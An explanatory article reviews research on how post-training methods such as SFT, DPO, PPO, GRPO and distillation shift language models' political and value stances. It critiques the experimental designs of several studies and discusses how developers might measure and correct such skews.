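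These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Of the WildChat conversations on the test's topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's relevant entries were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also shifted the models' stances.

The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers. Refusals can hide a skew without removing it. Suppose a model supports a policy in 52% of its answers, opposes it in 28% and stays neutral in 20%. After training, it refuses so often that the figures become 18.2%, 9.8% and 72%. It now looks much more even-handed, but 65% of the answers that take a side still support the policy, as before. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from balanced answers.

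### Why preference data often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They tried DPO, SimPO (a simpler variant of DPO), and PPO, which trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and rewards the assistant for answers that this model scores highly.

They describe the resulting changes as minimal to none, which slightly understates them. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 18 points, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. But most changes were smaller, and the general pattern from SFT usually remained.

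Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the model learns little about which side to take. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write one answer for and one against a position on each of 9,453 prompts. Training the small Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its support by 53 points on immigration and 84 on abortion. Training it to prefer the opposing answers raised its opposition by 46 and 90 points. Preference training can therefore overturn the stances a model has after SFT if the paired answers differ in values.

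PPO moved the same model by at most 8 points on these two topics, and SimPO's effects fell between those of PPO and DPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' formulas, and tested this by varying some of the formulas' settings. However, they ran DPO at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, and this alone could explain much of the difference. In another set of runs, PPO had a much larger effect, raising opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 54 points.

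### The values in human-feedback datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined what such datasets contain. They drew up seven categories of value from the philosophical literature, and five researchers labelled 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF by hand. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over all of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were right.

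| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The two information categories together make up 66% to 93% of each dataset. Prosocial and civic values, such as justice, well-being and empathy, are much rarer. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples of these values will handle questions about rights or compassion badly.

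This worry is reasonable, but the labels mostly record a conversation's topic. One example labeled as wisdom and knowledge is a question about which branch of the US military has the most personnel. A dataset full of such questions shows that people ask assistants for facts, not that they rank facts above justice. The smallest shares are also too small to trust. WebGPT's 0.04% is about 8 entries out of 19,578, far fewer than the classifier's mistakes.

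The comparison of stances within each pair of answers in *Value Drifts* is better evidence for the paper's explanation than the audit it also cites. The audit's nearly identical figures for preferred and rejected answers seem to support the explanation, but both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each entry, so its input was often much the same for both.

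The hand labelling also turned up some bad examples, including one in which somebody asks how to make society less beneficial to women and the preferred answer suggests a way to start. The datasets are a few years old, and Obi notes in The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025) that the companies may no longer use these versions.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

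Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the exact balance of opinion in their training data. They took Pew survey questions on which two groups of Americans most often give answers on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They reworded half of the questions for training and held out the other half.

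They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives each group's usual answer, its agreement with group 1 is:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score shows how much further the model leans than its training set. If $p$ is group 1's share of the training answers, then:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

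Suppose 70% of the training answers are the Democrats', and on 100 questions the model gives the Democrats' answer 68 times, the Republicans' 12 times and some other answer 20 times. Excluding the other answers, its agreement with the Democrats is $68/80 = 85\%$, so the amplification is $85 - 70 = 15$ points.

The real results were similar. After SFT, Llama 3.1 agreed with Democrats on 72% of the questions when 60% of the answers in the training text were the Democrats', and on 26% when 40% were. A 20-point change in the text produced a 46-point change in the model's agreement, a carry-over of 2.3.

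The next table averages Liu and colleagues' scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, leaving out the one-sided and perfectly balanced training sets. A model that always sided with the majority of its training set would score 25, one that matched the set's proportions would score 0, and one that stayed evenly split whatever the set contained would score −25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
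|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

A model can get a negative score even when most of the imbalance in its training set spreads to new questions. A score of −5, for example, means that a training set 25 points from an even split left the model about 20 points from an even split on questions it wasn't trained on. That spread is less surprising for party than it would be for most values, because someone who knows how Democrats answer 100 survey questions can guess many of their answers to the next 100.

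Part of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that had perfectly learned a 70/30 split in the examples would therefore appear to choose the majority answer every time. A user who asked repeatedly, and got answers in proportion to their probabilities, would see the majority answer 70% of the time.

They repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it, especially after SFT. But their alternative score has a similar problem. It measures which group's real survey answers the model is closer to, and the two groups' answers are often close together. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 0.7, exactly its share of the training examples, would count as fully Democratic.

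The methods differ more clearly in the models' confidence. On a scale from 0 (every option equally probable) to 1 (certainty), models trained on evenly split answers scored below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT followed by DPO. DPO therefore concentrated much more probability on one answer even when the examples were evenly divided, so sampling repeatedly would recover little of the minority view.

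Amplification largely disappeared when models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. They still learned the skew, so a model trained on a set with 70% of its answers from one group sided with that group about 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning examples to justify answers that the researchers had already chosen, so models that learn to reason by solving problems may behave differently.

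### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training could remove a preference. They started from eleven versions of each model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then varied the balance of opinion in the last stage of training and checked whether any mixture made the model side with the two parties equally often.

| Training path | Starting versions, out of eleven, that no mixture could balance |
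|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | None in any model |
| SFT, then DPO or GRPO | At most two in each model |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 in Llama, 5 in Qwen, 8 in OLMo |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 in Llama, 7 in Qwen, none in OLMo |

A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of answers from both sides balanced every version. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced.

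GRPO has a particular difficulty with confident models. It judges each answer by its reward $r_i$ relative to the other answers the model wrote to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each question. If all eight choose the same option, they all earn the same reward, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. DPO makes models confident, which may be why GRPO does so little to correct them afterwards.

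The comparison still exaggerates SFT's advantage in two ways. SFT's learning rate was forty times that of DPO and GRPO. Models on the three-stage paths had also had two rounds of training on the original mixture before the correction began, whereas the others had had one. SFT may well be the best tool for removing a preference even so.

A corrected model can also return to its earlier skew. Liu and colleagues gave Llama models another 40 examples that favoured the side opposite their current answers, all on questions outside the test. Among models on the three-stage paths that had started Republican and ended Democratic, 83% of the Democratic answers switched to Republican ones. For models that had been Democratic throughout, the figure was 28%. The earlier preference seems to remain in the model and to return easily.

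Balanced models had a different weakness. Among two-stage models, an instruction to ignore the question and give the other side's answer changed 58% of the answers from those that were neutral after both stages, but only 2% from those that were Republican after both.

### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this also passes on opinions. They took pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had each model answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for an opinion. They then trained three small models on the answers.

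The two students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination of training path, pair of groups, test and small model. A teacher might have passed on a habit of picking early options, which could look like a political view if one party's answers tend to come first in the survey. Such a habit can't easily explain the mathematics result, because those questions had no options. How the teachers passed on their opinions remains unclear.

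Neutral-looking data can therefore carry a skew, at least when it comes from a teacher model that researchers trained to express strong opinions. A tester could miss the skew by searching post-training data only for political content, or by assuming that answers to mathematics problems are harmless.

### Correcting a web skew

Neither set of experiments followed a skew from web text to a finished assistant. Bhatia and colleagues measured the base models' stances but left the effects of pretraining for later work. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure what their base models had learned in pretraining, because before SFT the models picked the first option for nearly every question. The results show that post-training can shift a model's stances a long way, but not how much of a particular web skew it removes. Tice and colleagues did find that the effects of pretraining text about AI behaviour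 partly survived post-training.

Post-training also replaces one sampling problem with another. The example answers come from particular people and models, so, as with web authors, it matters who they are, how much each contributes, and whether they say what they think. WildChat's users are people who choose to talk to a chatbot, and its answers reflect GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. Post-training data also doesn't necessarily lean the opposite way from pretraining data. In Ceron and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's post-training data leaned further left than its pretraining data.

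A small bias in this sample can matter more than a larger one on the web. Suppose the public is evenly split between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, but the web and an uncorrected model both favour the Democrats' by 60 to 40. The developer hires people to write new examples, and 60% of these happen to favour the Republicans' answers. If SFT then works as it did on Llama, the model will side with Democrats on only 26% of the questions. The correction will have turned a 10-point skew towards the Democrats into a 24-point skew towards the Republicans.

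On the other hand, this sample is far easier to control. Liu and colleagues' training set on party politics had only 2,500 examples. A developer can recruit writers as a survey recruits respondents, give each the same number of questions, and read everything they write, none of which is possible with billions of web pages. Post-training therefore seems the more practical place to correct a known skew on a specific question. It offers less for skews that nobody has listed, because a developer can't write balanced examples about a question nobody has thought of. A correction on party politics might spread to related questions, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests, but there is no comparable evidence for subjects such as the care of elderly parents.

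To check a correction, a tester should use questions that the developer didn't train on and draw many answers to each, since the most probable answer can hide a large minority of different answers. Repeating the test after a small amount of further training is also worthwhile, because people who adapt the model for their own use may bring the old skew back.
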